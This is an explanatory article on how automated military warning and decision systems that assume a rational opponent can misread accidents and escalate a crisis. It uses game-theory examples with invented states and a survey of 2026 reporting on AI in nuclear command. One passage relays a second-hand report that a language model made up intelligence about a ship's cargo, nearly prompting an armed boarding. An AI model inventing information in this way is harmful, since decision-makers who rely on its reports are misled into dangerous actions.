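# Automated strategic systems that assume a rational opponent, and the risk of accidental escalation

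## What it means for an automated system to assume a rational opponent

Armed forces use computers to detect attacks, estimate what an adversary is doing, recommend a response and, in some weapons, fire without waiting for a person. Most of these tasks require a model of the adversary. In the simplest model, the opponent always chooses the act that best serves its goals and carries it out without error. Nuclear strategy relies heavily on this rationality assumption, because a threat of retaliation only works on someone who weighs consequences. Real adversaries also make mistakes, misread signals and lose control of equipment. A system that does not account for this can treat an accident as a reason to fire. The result would be accidental escalation, a rise in the level of conflict that neither side intended, caused by error, malfunction or misreading.

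In an invented case, two nuclear-armed states, Arden and Boria, are in a naval standoff when one of Arden's satellites detects the heat of a single rocket rising from a Borian missile field. Arden's warning computer matches the plume to a known missile, projects a path that ends in Arden, and must then report Boria's intent to the duty officer. Boria's other 399 missiles of this type have not moved. If the software's designers assumed that Boria never errs, the program must treat the launch as deliberate and can only look for its purpose. The missile might be meant to blind Arden's radars before the rest follow. But the same assumption also suggests that the satellite may be wrong, because a rational government would be unlikely to start a nuclear war with one missile and leave its enemy free to retaliate. Which conclusion the program reaches depends on how likely its designers thought errors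 were beforehand.

### Rationality, equilibrium and deterrence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines game theory as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes that none of them may have intended. "Rational" has a narrow meaning here. A player ranks the possible outcomes, the theorist turns the ranking into numbers called utilities, and a rational player chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The player's goals need not be decent or even sane. A leader who values revenge above the survival of his own cities is rational in this sense as long as he pursues revenge efficiently. An attack that looks mad from outside may therefore be rational for an attacker whose utilities the other side has guessed wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* treats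 whether people choose this way, and whether they ought to, as the two main philosophical problems with the theory.

A best response is the act that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what it believes the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. In symbols, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy σᵢ,

uᵢ(σ*ᵢ, σ*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(σᵢ, σ*₋ᵢ),

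where uᵢ is the player's utility, the stars mark the equilibrium strategies and −i stands for everybody else. A reference entry titled *Game Theory* splits the idea into two conditions: each player acts optimally on its beliefs, and the beliefs are correct. It follows that any outcome off the equilibrium means somebody either chose badly or misperceived the situation. Accidents consist of little else.

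Assuming a rational opponent does not always predict what it will do, because a game can have more than one equilibrium. *Effect of disclosing the relation between effort and unit reliability* reports an economic experiment in which two workers spend tokens to keep two units running, in a system that fails if either unit fails. Both spending nothing is an equilibrium, and so is both spending six tokens. A worker who knows only that the other is rational cannot tell which equilibrium he is playing. A state with a rational rival can face the same problem, since restraint may be the best response to restraint, and striking first may be the best response to an expected strike.

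Deterrence applies this reasoning to threats. Suppose an attacker gains 10 from a first strike if the victim does not retaliate, loses 100 if the victim does, and gets 0 for not striking. If the victim retaliates with probability *r*, the strike is worth 10(1 − *r*) − 100*r*, or 10 − 110*r*, which falls below zero once *r* passes 1/11, about 9 per cent. These figures are invented, but in general a fairly small chance of terrible retaliation is enough to deter an attacker who does this calculation. The calculation does not include the possibility of a launch that nobody decided on.

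If both sides can destroy each other, carrying out a nuclear threat invites a devastating counterstrike, so a rational target may doubt that a rational opponent would do it (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026). A state may also fear that a first strike would destroy its missiles on the ground. Under a launch-on-warning policy, it would avoid this by retaliating after it detects an attack but before the attack lands, which leaves less time to decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for verifying a strike and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which sensors detect later, could cut it to less than 10 minutes.

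### Three events that look like an attack

A calculated attack is what the rationality assumption describes. Three other events can put the same track on Arden's screen.

One possibility is an irrational attack, in which someone in Boria with the authority to launch gave the order in panic or rage, against even his own ends. Another is a mistaken launch, in which the missile is real but nobody decided to launch it, or the decision rested on a false belief. A crew may confuse a drill with an order, or a circuit may fail. Game theorists call this kind of slip a tremble, meaning a small probability that a player does something other than what it chose. Borian commanders might also have believed a false report that Arden had fired first. They would then be choosing well on bad information, which violates the condition about beliefs but not the one about choice. The last possibility is a false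 alarm, in which no missile exists and Arden's own sensors or software are at fault.

The right response differs in each case. A false alarm requires none. Arden may lose a city after a mistaken launch, and the best it can do is try to intercept the warhead, telephone the other capital and hold its fire, because retaliation would turn an accident into a war. An irrational attacker may launch more missiles after the first, though it may still be possible to deter the attacker's colleagues.

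*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several uses of machine learning in early warning: comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, spotting odd sensor readings that point to broken equipment, and, in software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. These uses help prevent false alarms, but they do not show whether anyone meant to fire. Agahi likewise notes that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat requires political and military context that AI systems may lack. Better sensors would therefore make Arden surer that the missile exists without explaining why it was launched, and Arden would have to rely mostly on the model of the opponent to judge intent.

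### How the assumption gets into a system

A designer can build in the assumption of a rational opponent, most plainly by writing a program that solves for equilibria. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* presents one such program, NashEq Finder, built to study microbial communities. It takes a table of payoffs for every pair of strategies and marks a cell with 1 if neither player could do better by switching alone, and with 0 otherwise. The rationality assumption is in this test, which rejects any pair in which one side blunders. The same code would run on payoffs for missile forces. The resulting plan would be a best response to an opponent who plays its part in the equilibrium. But the Nash condition does not require the plan to be good in situations such an opponent would never cause, and a mistaken launch creates such a situation.

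A system can also acquire the assumption through training, without anyone programming it explicitly. In self-play, a program improves by playing against copies of itself. The copies improve too, so late in training it may seldom meet an opponent who makes the mistakes a tired officer would. Language models learn from text instead. AI Frontiers' commentary points out that no training data on fighting a nuclear war exist, and that the civilian models now entering military systems learned largely from the open internet. Such a model must have learned about nuclear adversaries from what people have written about them in strategy, history, journalism and a good deal of fiction. Only tests can show whether that mixture inclines a model to treat every act as deliberate.

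Doctrine can build the assumption of a rational opponent into software that contains no model of an opponent. Somebody decides how many tracks set off an alert, what confidence level the sensor data must reach, and how many minutes may pass before the question goes to a head of government. These settings reflect a view of the enemy, since a staff that expects a calculated surprise attack will want lower thresholds and shorter deadlines than one more worried about accidents. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) describes how the United States turned increasingly to computers as the flight time of enemy weapons fell from hours for bombers to minutes for missiles, so that it could retaliate or pre-empt in time. An assumption built in through such settings is hard to find afterwards, because an auditor who reads the code sees only a number.

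### Warning, decision support and automatic launch

The damage this assumption can do depends on what the system is used for. Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to monitor its nuclear weapons and to order or withhold their use. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists five functions in American doctrine: managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing forces once a decision is made.

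An early-warning system is a monitoring system whose satellites, radars and computers detect launches and report them to commanders. In principle, it needs no theory of the enemy. Decision-support software does need such a theory, because it assesses a situation or recommends actions to a person who decides. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish decision support from automated self-defence, in which a machine both works out a course of action and carries it out. With decision support, people make the final decision, but they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it.

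A case from outside nuclear command shows how much can depend on advice alone. Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた* relays a CNN report of 18 September 2026 about an American operation that spring. Armed troops were flying to board a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters, on information that it carried parts for nuclear weapons. Minutes before the operation began, officials seeking further confirmation found that a language model had made the information up, apparently by combining secret intercepts with material from the internet. The account is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources. If it is right, the model's error was about the cargo rather than China's intentions, but an error about what a rival is shipping quickly leads to false beliefs about its plans.

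An automatic launch system fires on its own assessment, without a human decision. The nearest historical precedent is the Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, which, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, would pass launch authority to a lower-level officer if contact with the leadership failed. The appeal of automating the launch as well is that it could make the threat more credible, since a computer would retaliate even when retaliation had become pointless. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on over 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. When the threat was automated, the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe it, and the parliamentarians were nine points more likely to support backing down. The parliamentarians did not, on average,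 find the automated threat more believable, so the effect on them may come from uncertainty. Either way, the threat only helps against an opponent who understands it and has full control of its own forces. In the scenario, a sensor report of NATO intervention would trigger the strike, and a stray patrol or a faulty radar could produce such a report.

### Automation in nuclear command in 2026

Nuclear operations used automation long before the newer AI that is now in dispute. McDonnell and colleagues date American use of computers in these operations to the late 1950s, when the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment network combined radar tracks of incoming bombers and directed interceptors towards them. Agahi writes that today's early-warning systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically and that human operators interpret the result.

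Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts who had written on the subject in 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some effort continued, for instance on the cybersecurity of nuclear communications. AI Frontiers' commentary argues that the armed forces have little to gain because nuclear weapons mostly go to large targets that planners chose in advance, while the software excels at finding small moving ones. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

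*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, takes the opposite view. Isabelle Williams writes that AI already helps with intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision-making across the nuclear enterprise, and can influence how leaders interpret a warning or judge an adversary's intentions.

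Much of this disagreement is about which systems count as part of nuclear command. Both sides could accept the view of Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He reported in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems, but he called indirect integration through neighbouring systems almost certain.

*Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a current solicitation from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), is a borderline case. It has a deadline of 24 September 2026 and seeks software that fuses satellite, radar and intelligence data, attributes events to particular actors, uncovers "predictive threat behaviors" and shows results within five seconds. The output would go to analysts and, machine to machine, into automated command workflows. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify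 space and missile threats* (2026) presents the project as an aid to missile defence, and DIU does not describe it as nuclear. But a program that predicts how an adversary behaves needs a model of that adversary, and its users may one day include people with nuclear responsibilities.

### What public sources cannot settle

Nobody outside government can check which models of the opponent run inside warning and command networks, or what their thresholds are. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate nuclear command and communications systems, by Shanahan's count, and many more networks feed into them. Shanahan's "no evidence" statement is informed testimony, but a lack of public evidence proves little about programmes that states keep secret. McDonnell and colleagues searched open sources in English, Russian and Mandarin and still could not say how much of Perimeter works automatically.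 A government that announces an automatic launch system may be bluffing, and Schwartz and Horowitz doubt that anyone could verify the claim, since no state would hand over the source code. Promises to keep humans in control are hard to check for the same reason. Erskine and Miller expect AI to inform decisions to go to war, but they call this forecast speculative.

No war is known to have started because such a system misjudged an opponent, so the evidence is indirect. Formal theory can show what follows if a system strictly assumes a rational opponent, but not how often real systems do. Cold War archives preserve some of the enemy models that earlier planners put into computers. Reports of false alarms and misread acts are the closest evidence to a real case, but they cover only incidents that became public, and people usually had a chance to step in. In laboratory games, programs play against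 imperfect humans for small stakes. Simulated crises put language models in the place of national leaders, and experiments on people measure how far they follow a machine's advice when it is wrong.

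## How a model of a rational opponent reads a mistake

Assuming that the opponent never errs is sometimes the safest choice for a designer. The clearest case is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. Suppose Arden must send a convoy by a northern or a southern route, and Boria has one submarine, which can search only one of them. If Boria guesses right, the submarine sinks two ships in the north or one in the south, where there is more cover. If Boria guesses wrong, it sinks none. Arden's minimax strategy, the plan whose worst expected result is as good as possible, is to choose at random and go north one time in three. The submarine then sinks an average of two-thirds of a ship whether it searches the north (1/3 × 2) or the south (2/3 × 1).

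This guarantee holds however badly the submarine's captain plays, because Arden worked out its plan against the most damaging replies. If the captain stays in port by mistake, Arden loses nothing. If he searches the north every time out of habit, Arden still loses two-thirds of a ship on average. A planner who knew of the habit could send every convoy south and lose none, but Arden misses this opportunity because it assumes a perfect opponent.

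In a zero-sum game, an act that hurts Boria must help Arden. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Game Theory* notes that minimax reasoning settles such games but that most games lack the property that makes it work. A crisis between two nuclear-armed states is not zero-sum, because a blunder by Boria could lead to a war that ruins Arden too.

### Predicting whether the opponent will give way

The game of Chicken is the usual model of a confrontation that both sides can lose. Suppose an Ardenian and a Borian warship are heading straight for each other, and each captain can yield or stand firm. The table gives Arden's payoff first and Boria's second.

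| | Boria yields | Boria stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Arden stands firm** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

In the convoy game, Arden's safest plan was also its equilibrium plan. In Chicken, the two can differ. Yielding is safest because Arden never loses more than 1, but if Boria expected Arden to yield every time, it would always stand firm. Standing firm is Arden's move in an equilibrium where Boria yields, but it doesn't protect Arden if Boria also stands firm. A program that computes the equilibria and picks the one with the best payoff for its own side therefore no longer has the limit on losses that made the method safe in the convoy game.

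Like the earlier experiment with two workers, Chicken has more than one equilibrium, so Arden cannot predict what Boria will do just from knowing that Boria is rational. Equilibrium analysis usually assumes common knowledge of rationality, which Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, describe as all players being rational and all knowing it. This assumption can lead a machine player to misjudge people. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, observe that in many games even common knowledge of rationality rules out few or no actions.

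Arden can try to settle the matter by moving first. It hands the helm to a program and announces that the ship will hold its course. Boria must now choose between payoffs of −1 and −100, so a rational Boria yields and Arden gets 1.

But the Borian ship might not turn. Its rudder could jam, the announcement might not reach the bridge, or the captain could be too angry to care. If *q* is the probability that Boria fails to yield, committing earns Arden

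(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−100) = 1 − 101*q*.

This is positive only when *q* is below 1/101, or about 1 per cent. At 2 per cent the commitment earns −1.02, slightly worse than giving way at the start. A program that sets *q* to zero always commits, because the term for the collision vanishes and the commitment earns 1. It would do so even if the payoff for a collision were −1,000,000 instead of −100. If Boria has installed the same program and the two announcements cross, both ships hold their course.

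People do not seem to trust one another's rationality to this degree. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) describes a game in which one player can take a sure sum or leave the outcome to a stranger. The stranger can then either leave both of them with nothing or give the first player a million dollars and himself one dollar. A rational stranger takes the dollar, so the first player should refuse any sure sum below a million. Most of the people Rosenthal asked wanted to know more about the stranger. When he told them that the stranger was very sensible and would remain anonymous, they always said they would settle for less than a million. The poll was informal, and Rosenthal does not report how many people he asked. Still, if money is all that counts, someone who would settle for $900,000 is acting as though the stranger might err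 up to 10 per cent of the time.

Rosenthal proposed treating the other player's move as a risk, like the weather. The first player should estimate how likely each reply is and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. He suggested that a later player might depart from the equilibrium by mistake, because they decided that working out the whole game was not worth the effort, or because they had a different view of what is rational. He offered no general method for estimating the probabilities, and admitted that this was a major gap. The gap is serious for a military system, since the decision in Chicken depends on whether *q* is 0.5 or 2 per cent.

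Deterrence relies on some doubt about the opponent's rationality. In the earlier example of a first strike worth 10, a chance of retaliation above 9 per cent was enough to deter. But if the attacker's software assumes that the victim cares only about its surviving people and never acts against that goal, it will put the chance of retaliation at zero, because striking back would save nobody. It will then value the strike at the full 10. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, rejects equilibria that rest on such threats, because it is irrational to expect a rational player to do something that does not serve him. Rosenthal similarly concludes that a player can believe such a threat only if the one who makes it may not be a utility maximiser. The software could also be wrong about the victim's goals, which may include revenge.

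### Letting the opponent err by degrees

A fixed *q* ignores how much a mistake would cost the person who makes it. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey took that cost into account in 1995 with quantal response, a model of choice in which better acts are more likely but worse ones still occur. In the common logit version, a player chooses act *a* with probability

P(*a*) = exp(λU(*a*)) / Σ exp(λU(*b*)),

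where U(*a*) is the act's expected payoff and the sum runs over every available act *b*. The parameter λ sets how sharply the player responds to differences in payoff. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) calls it precision. At zero the player picks at random, and as it grows without limit the player's choice approaches a best response. The rationality assumption is thus the extreme case in which λ is infinite.

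Once Arden has committed in the game of Chicken, Boria gets −1 from yielding and −100 from standing firm. The probability that it stands firm is

*q* = exp(−100λ) / [exp(−λ) + exp(−100λ)] = 1 / [1 + exp(99λ)].

Arden breaks even when *q* is 1/101, which requires exp(99λ) = 100, so λ = ln(100)/99, or about 0.047. The result is sensitive to small changes in λ around this point. With λ at 0.06, Boria fails to yield about 0.3 per cent of the time and the commitment earns 0.73. With λ at 0.03, the failure rate is 4.9 per cent and the commitment loses almost 4.

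The figure of 0.047 applies only to this payoff table. As *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) explains, λ multiplies payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by ten divides the fitted λ by ten. Arden's break-even point would then be 0.0047, although nothing about the ships had changed. An analyst cannot use a λ fitted to volunteers who played for a few dollars in a model of a nuclear crisis, because nobody knows how many dollars a lost city should count for.

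Some errors do not become rarer as the stakes rise. A captain may well concentrate harder when a collision would kill his crew, but his steering gear will fail at the same rate. If it jams on 2 per cent of occasions, *q* cannot fall below 2 per cent however precise the captain is, and Arden's commitment loses even against a perfectly rational opponent. A realistic model needs at least two error rates: one for mistakes of judgement, which varies with the stakes, and one for equipment failures, which does not.

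When both sides choose at once, each side's errors also affect what the other should do. A quantal response equilibrium is a pair of noisy strategies in which each side responds, with its usual errors, to the noisy strategy of the other. Rosenthal had worked through a forerunner of this idea. In his example two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue, and each chooses the better action with probability 0.5 + 0.4*D*, up to a maximum of 1, where *D* is the difference in payoff. At the last move stopping is better by 1, so the player wrongly continues 10 per cent of the time. The player before him therefore loses less by continuing, and does so 22 per cent of the time. One move earlier, the error rate is about 36 per cent. Further back, continuing becomes the better choice. In every Nash equilibrium of the game the first player stops at once. A small chance of error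 at the last move is therefore enough to overturn the Nash prediction for the first move, and a program that assumes perfect play would misjudge even a very capable opponent who was allowing for other people's errors.

Some software already drops the assumption that an opponent is rational. *EvoQRE* (2026) simulates road traffic using quantal response, which treats better actions as more likely but not certain. A model in which drivers never err would be of little use for testing safety. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) gives methods for playing against opponents modeled this way, and notes that the logit version has several deployed applications. Designers can therefore build such a model of a nuclear opponent, but they lack the data to set its parameters.

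Allowing for error also has drawbacks. If Arden backs down whenever it thinks Boria is unreliable, Boria gains by seeming unreliable. Boria could stage a few reckless manoeuvres, push Arden's estimate of *q* above 2 per cent, and win every later confrontation. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry has a milder example, in which a player who insures herself against an irrational opponent cuts her expected payoff from 10 to 5. A program that sets *q* to zero cannot fall for Boria's bluff, but if Boria is not bluffing, the program loses 100 in Chicken, compared with the 1 it stood to gain.

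Rothe, an economist, suggests a compromise that does not require a detailed theory of error. A player gives some weight to the possibility that the opponent is not rational, and in that event values each strategy at its minimax payoff, the worst it could bring. With a weight of 2 per cent, committing in Chicken is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−100), which is again −1.02. This is cautious, because a confused captain may well turn the right way by luck. The designer must still guess the weight, but 2 per cent is easier to defend than zero.

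### Working back from an act to its purpose

Warning systems mostly face the reverse problem, in which the opponent has already acted and the question is why. Suppose a Borian fighter has locked its targeting radar on an Ardenian ship. Bayes' rule combines three quantities to estimate the chance that an attack is under way: how likely an attack was beforehand, how often attackers do this, and how often peaceful opponents do it. In symbols,

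P(attack | act) = P(act | attack)P(attack) / [P(act | attack)P(attack) + P(act | peace)P(peace)].

Suppose the prior probability of an attack, before the radar comes on, is 0.001, and an attacker uses the radar in this way half the time. A million such encounters would include 1,000 attacks, 500 of them with a radar lock. The probability that a lock signals an attack depends on how many of the 999,000 peaceful encounters also include one.

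| How often a peaceful pilot does it by mistake | Peaceful locks per million encounters | Probability of attack after a lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 4.8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 83% |
| Never | 0 | 100% |

The program can therefore interpret the same radar signal as almost certain peace or certain war, depending on the error rate someone entered beforehand. If that rate is zero, the prior no longer matters, and the program would put the probability of an attack at 100 per cent even if its designers had believed an attack to be a one-in-a-billion event. Later evidence cannot lower that figure, because under Bayes' rule a possibility given zero probability stays at zero. If Boria telephoned two minutes later to apologise for a faulty switch, the program would have to treat the call as part of the attack.

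This error rate is hard to measure precisely. An analyst needs about 300 peaceful encounters without the mistake to be 95 per cent confident that peaceful pilots make it less than 1 per cent of the time, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.01 per cent. Few military acts that would matter in a crisis happen that often in peacetime, so the designer will usually have to choose a rate, and two defensible choices can produce different results.

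Designers can at least easily keep a program's estimate of the chance of a mistake from reaching zero. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* includes a game in which a program estimates how often its opponent challenges claims. The estimate starts at 0.4. After each round, the program combines 60 per cent of the old value with 40 per cent of a new one, which is either 0.2 or 0.6 depending on how the opponent behaved, so the estimate always stays between 0.2 and 0.6. A warning program could have a similar floor under its estimate of Borian error. The floor would not make the estimate right, but it would let the program take the telephone call into account.

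Models such as quantal response improve predictions in Chicken by allowing for mistakes, but they can make the problem worse because they treat the most disastrous mistakes as the least likely. Roger Myerson built a similar idea into his *proper equilibrium* of 1978, in which, as Hillas and Kohlberg describe it, players make mistakes less often the more those mistakes hurt them. An accidental missile launch would be about as disastrous a mistake as a state can make, so a program using such a model would assign it a tiny probability. By the arithmetic in the table, the program would then calculate that a real launch was almost certainly deliberate. That estimate is sensible if the only possible error is a bad decision by a careful government, but it is badly wrong if a short circuit can also cause a launch.

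### A plan or a slip

Bayes' rule can also fail to give an answer. If neither a rational attacker nor an error-free peaceful state would ever do what Boria has just done, both terms in the formula are zero, so the program must divide zero by zero. Rosenthal gives an example in which one player gets to move only if the other has already departed from every Nash equilibrium. The player must then decide whether to ignore this evidence or expect more odd behaviour. Rosenthal thought it hopeless to say anything sensible about that decision without information from outside the model.

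Game theorists have proposed two main ways to interpret a surprising act. In forward induction, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens developed in the 1980s, a player assumes the act was purposeful and looks for a purpose that would make it rational. In van Damme's summary, players should interpret past acts, whenever possible, as "part of a grand plan that is globally optimal". Reinhard Selten's alternative is to treat the act as a tremble, meaning an unintended mistake.

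Hillas and Kohlberg present a game from Kohlberg and Mertens in which the two readings lead to opposite replies. In a version with ships, Boria can keep its fleet in port, which gives Boria 2 and Arden 5. If the fleet sails, each side must choose Boria's terms or Arden's for a settlement, without knowing the other's choice. If both choose Boria's terms, Boria gets 4 and Arden 1. If both choose Arden's, Boria gets 1 and Arden 4. If their choices differ, the fleets clash and both get 0. Both sides have always understood that any settlement would be on Arden's terms, so a rational Boria should stay in port and take its 2.

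When the fleet sails, forward induction implies that Boria means to insist on its own terms, because it gave up a certain 2 and could get at most 1 on Arden's terms. Arden should therefore give in and accept 1. Under Selten's reading, the fleet sailed because somebody misread an order. That mistake does not change what Boria will do next, so Arden should hold to its own terms and expect 4. Acting on the wrong reading leads to a clash. With these payoffs, giving in is better only if Arden is more than 80 per cent sure that Boria sailed on purpose to claim its own terms.

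Forward induction leads Arden to make a concession in this game. With other payoffs it would lead Arden to fire, and an accident would then be more dangerous the more the side that commits it loses. A rational state gives up something valuable only to get something better. A lost patrol boat that forfeits a small advantage would therefore suggest a small ambition, while a stray missile that forfeits the peace would suggest one of the few, frightening ambitions worth more than peace.

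Forward induction follows from modest requirements, so a designer cannot dismiss it as paranoia. Govindan and Wilson's *On Forward Induction* (2009) proves this for two-player games without special coincidences in the payoffs. An outcome of such a game satisfies forward induction if it survives every way of redrawing the game that leaves the real strategic options unchanged. Anyone who thinks that a rational solution should not depend on how the analyst draws the game is therefore committed to reading surprises as purposeful. However, the proof is about players who choose without error, and it gives no reason to expect that of a real navy.

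Selten introduced trembles in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* because an equilibrium may prescribe foolish behaviour in parts of a game that the players never expect to reach. If every act has some small probability, the players might reach any part of the game, so a good strategy has to make sense everywhere. The theorist then lets these probabilities shrink towards zero and keeps the strategies that remain optimal. A program built on this idea would have a sensible plan for what to do after a Borian slip, but it would still commit in Chicken, because *q* is zero in the limit.

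*Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games*, another of Rothe's papers, treats the tremble reading as logically consistent but questions whether it is empirically plausible. The theory requires a player to keep regarding an opponent as rational after the opponent acts irrationally. A crew that has made one serious mistake may be tired, badly trained or working with damaged equipment, and is then more likely to make another. Selten's model leaves out this possibility because its trembles are independent.

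Game theorists disagree about whether a theory of rational play needs to include errors. Robert Aumann, whom Hillas and Kohlberg quote, held in 1987 that "True rationality requires 'noise'", by which he meant that players must give some small probability to one another's irrationality. Hillas and Kohlberg disagree. They argue that a theory without mistakes is more general, since an analyst can always write the chance of error into the rules of the game. In principle this answers the objection to the rationality assumption, because the jammed rudder becomes a chance move and the captains remain perfectly rational. But the theory is safe to use only if the designer includes that chance, and a designer who assumes flawless execution leaves it out.

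Arden might also conclude from the surprise that it was wrong about Boria's goals or rationality. This is often the most reasonable response, but it weakens the theory. Hillas and Kohlberg report work by Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine showing that if a surprising act can mean that the whole game differs from the one described, then any Nash equilibrium can sustain itself. Once a surprise may mean anything, Arden can no longer use game theory to predict which equilibrium to expect.

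### An attack too small to make sense

In most of the examples so far, assuming a rational opponent makes conflict more likely after a mistake, but it can also make conflict less likely. One argument is that no rational government would start a nuclear war with one missile or a handful. If that is true, Bayes' rule gives zero probability to an attack when a warning shows so few missiles, and the warning must be false. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of a few American missiles to be false, partly through similar reasoning.

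The conclusion follows only if calculated attacks and false alarms are the only possibilities. Suppose that, of 100 single-missile reports from Arden's sensors over a very long period, 99 are false alarms, one is a real missile that a Borian officer launched in a rage or without authority, and none is a calculated attack. A program that considers only calculated attacks and false alarms would classify all 100 as false alarms and be right 99 times. If Arden improved its sensors until they produced only one such false alarm over the same period, half of the single-missile reports would be real, but the program would still classify both as false alarms. The inference becomes less reliable as the sensors improve, because better sensors reduce false alarms but do not prevent unauthorised launches.

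*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* counts both mistaken and unauthorised use as routes to accidental escalation. Arden should not retaliate whether the report is false or the launch was unauthorised. But a program that mistakes an unauthorised launch for a false alarm would also cancel the interceptors, the warning to the city in the missile's path and the call to Boria's leaders.

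A rational attacker could also exploit the rule. If Boria learns that Arden dismisses any attack by fewer than five missiles, it could begin a war by firing four at Arden's radars. Van Damme requires that a theory of rational play give players who know it no reason to depart from it. The rule that small attacks are always false alarms fails this test because it gives a rational enemy a reason to launch a small attack. Arden could avoid this problem by responding to a small attack with a delay in retaliation while it checks other sensors and readies its interceptors. That works if enough of its own missiles would survive the first few warheads. A state that expects to lose its missiles on the ground is much less able to wait.

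## How retaliation and fear amplify errors

When one side misreads an act and responds, the other side has to interpret the response, and the exchange can escalate beyond the original mistake. Game theorists study such exchanges with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet once both defect and get 1 point each instead of 3. Players who meet repeatedly can do better, because each can punish a defection in the next round.

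The best-known strategy for this game is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reran the second one 25,000 times with the original 63 programs, and tit for tat came first in 63 per cent of the runs. But these tournaments left out accidents, since every move took effect exactly as the program chose it.

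### A feud from one slip

Suppose Arden and Boria both play tit for tat with their patrol ships in a disputed strait. Cooperating means keeping a safe distance, and defecting means cutting across the other ship's path. In round 2 a Borian helmsman cuts across by mistake.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arden** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
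| **Boria** | cooperates | defects (slip) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| **Payoffs (Arden, Boria)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |

Arden punishes the slip in round 3, Boria retaliates in round 4, and they keep alternating. Each now averages 2.5 a round. Both ships' programs are working correctly and neither captain wants a feud, but only another slip can stop the retaliation.

The next slip restores cooperation only if the side that is due to retaliate cooperates by accident. If the side that is due to cooperate defects by accident, both defect in that round and then keep copying each other's defection, earning 1 point each per round, until one of them slips again.

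Let *e* be the probability that a player does the opposite of what it chose, which is the tremble of the previous section. When *e* is small, two cooperating players fall into a feud with probability of about 2*e* per round, because either can slip. A feud ends in peace with probability *e* and in mutual defection with probability *e*. Mutual defection turns back into a feud with probability 2*e*. These movements balance when the players spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half of it feuding and a quarter in mutual defection. The long-run average payoff is therefore

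¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

The error rate cancels out, so any constant rate, however small, eventually lowers the average from 3 to 2.25, which is what two players would earn if they chose by tossing coins. Wu and Axelrod (1995) credit this result to Per Molander in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

The error rate determines how quickly the expected payoff falls. With errors on 1 per cent of moves, it falls to about 2.7 after 35 rounds and 2.3 after 150. With one error in a million moves, a comparable decline takes hundreds of thousands of rounds, so two very reliable navies might never experience it.

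The figure of 2.25 also depends on accidents being able to restore cooperation as easily as they break it. Herrera and Kydd (2023), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, focus on errors that turn cooperation into defection, which they regard as the greater problem between states. A crew can more easily fire by accident than hold its fire by accident. If all errors turn cooperation into defection, the second badly timed error leaves both sides defecting permanently, and their long-run average is 1.

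### Forgiving and apologising

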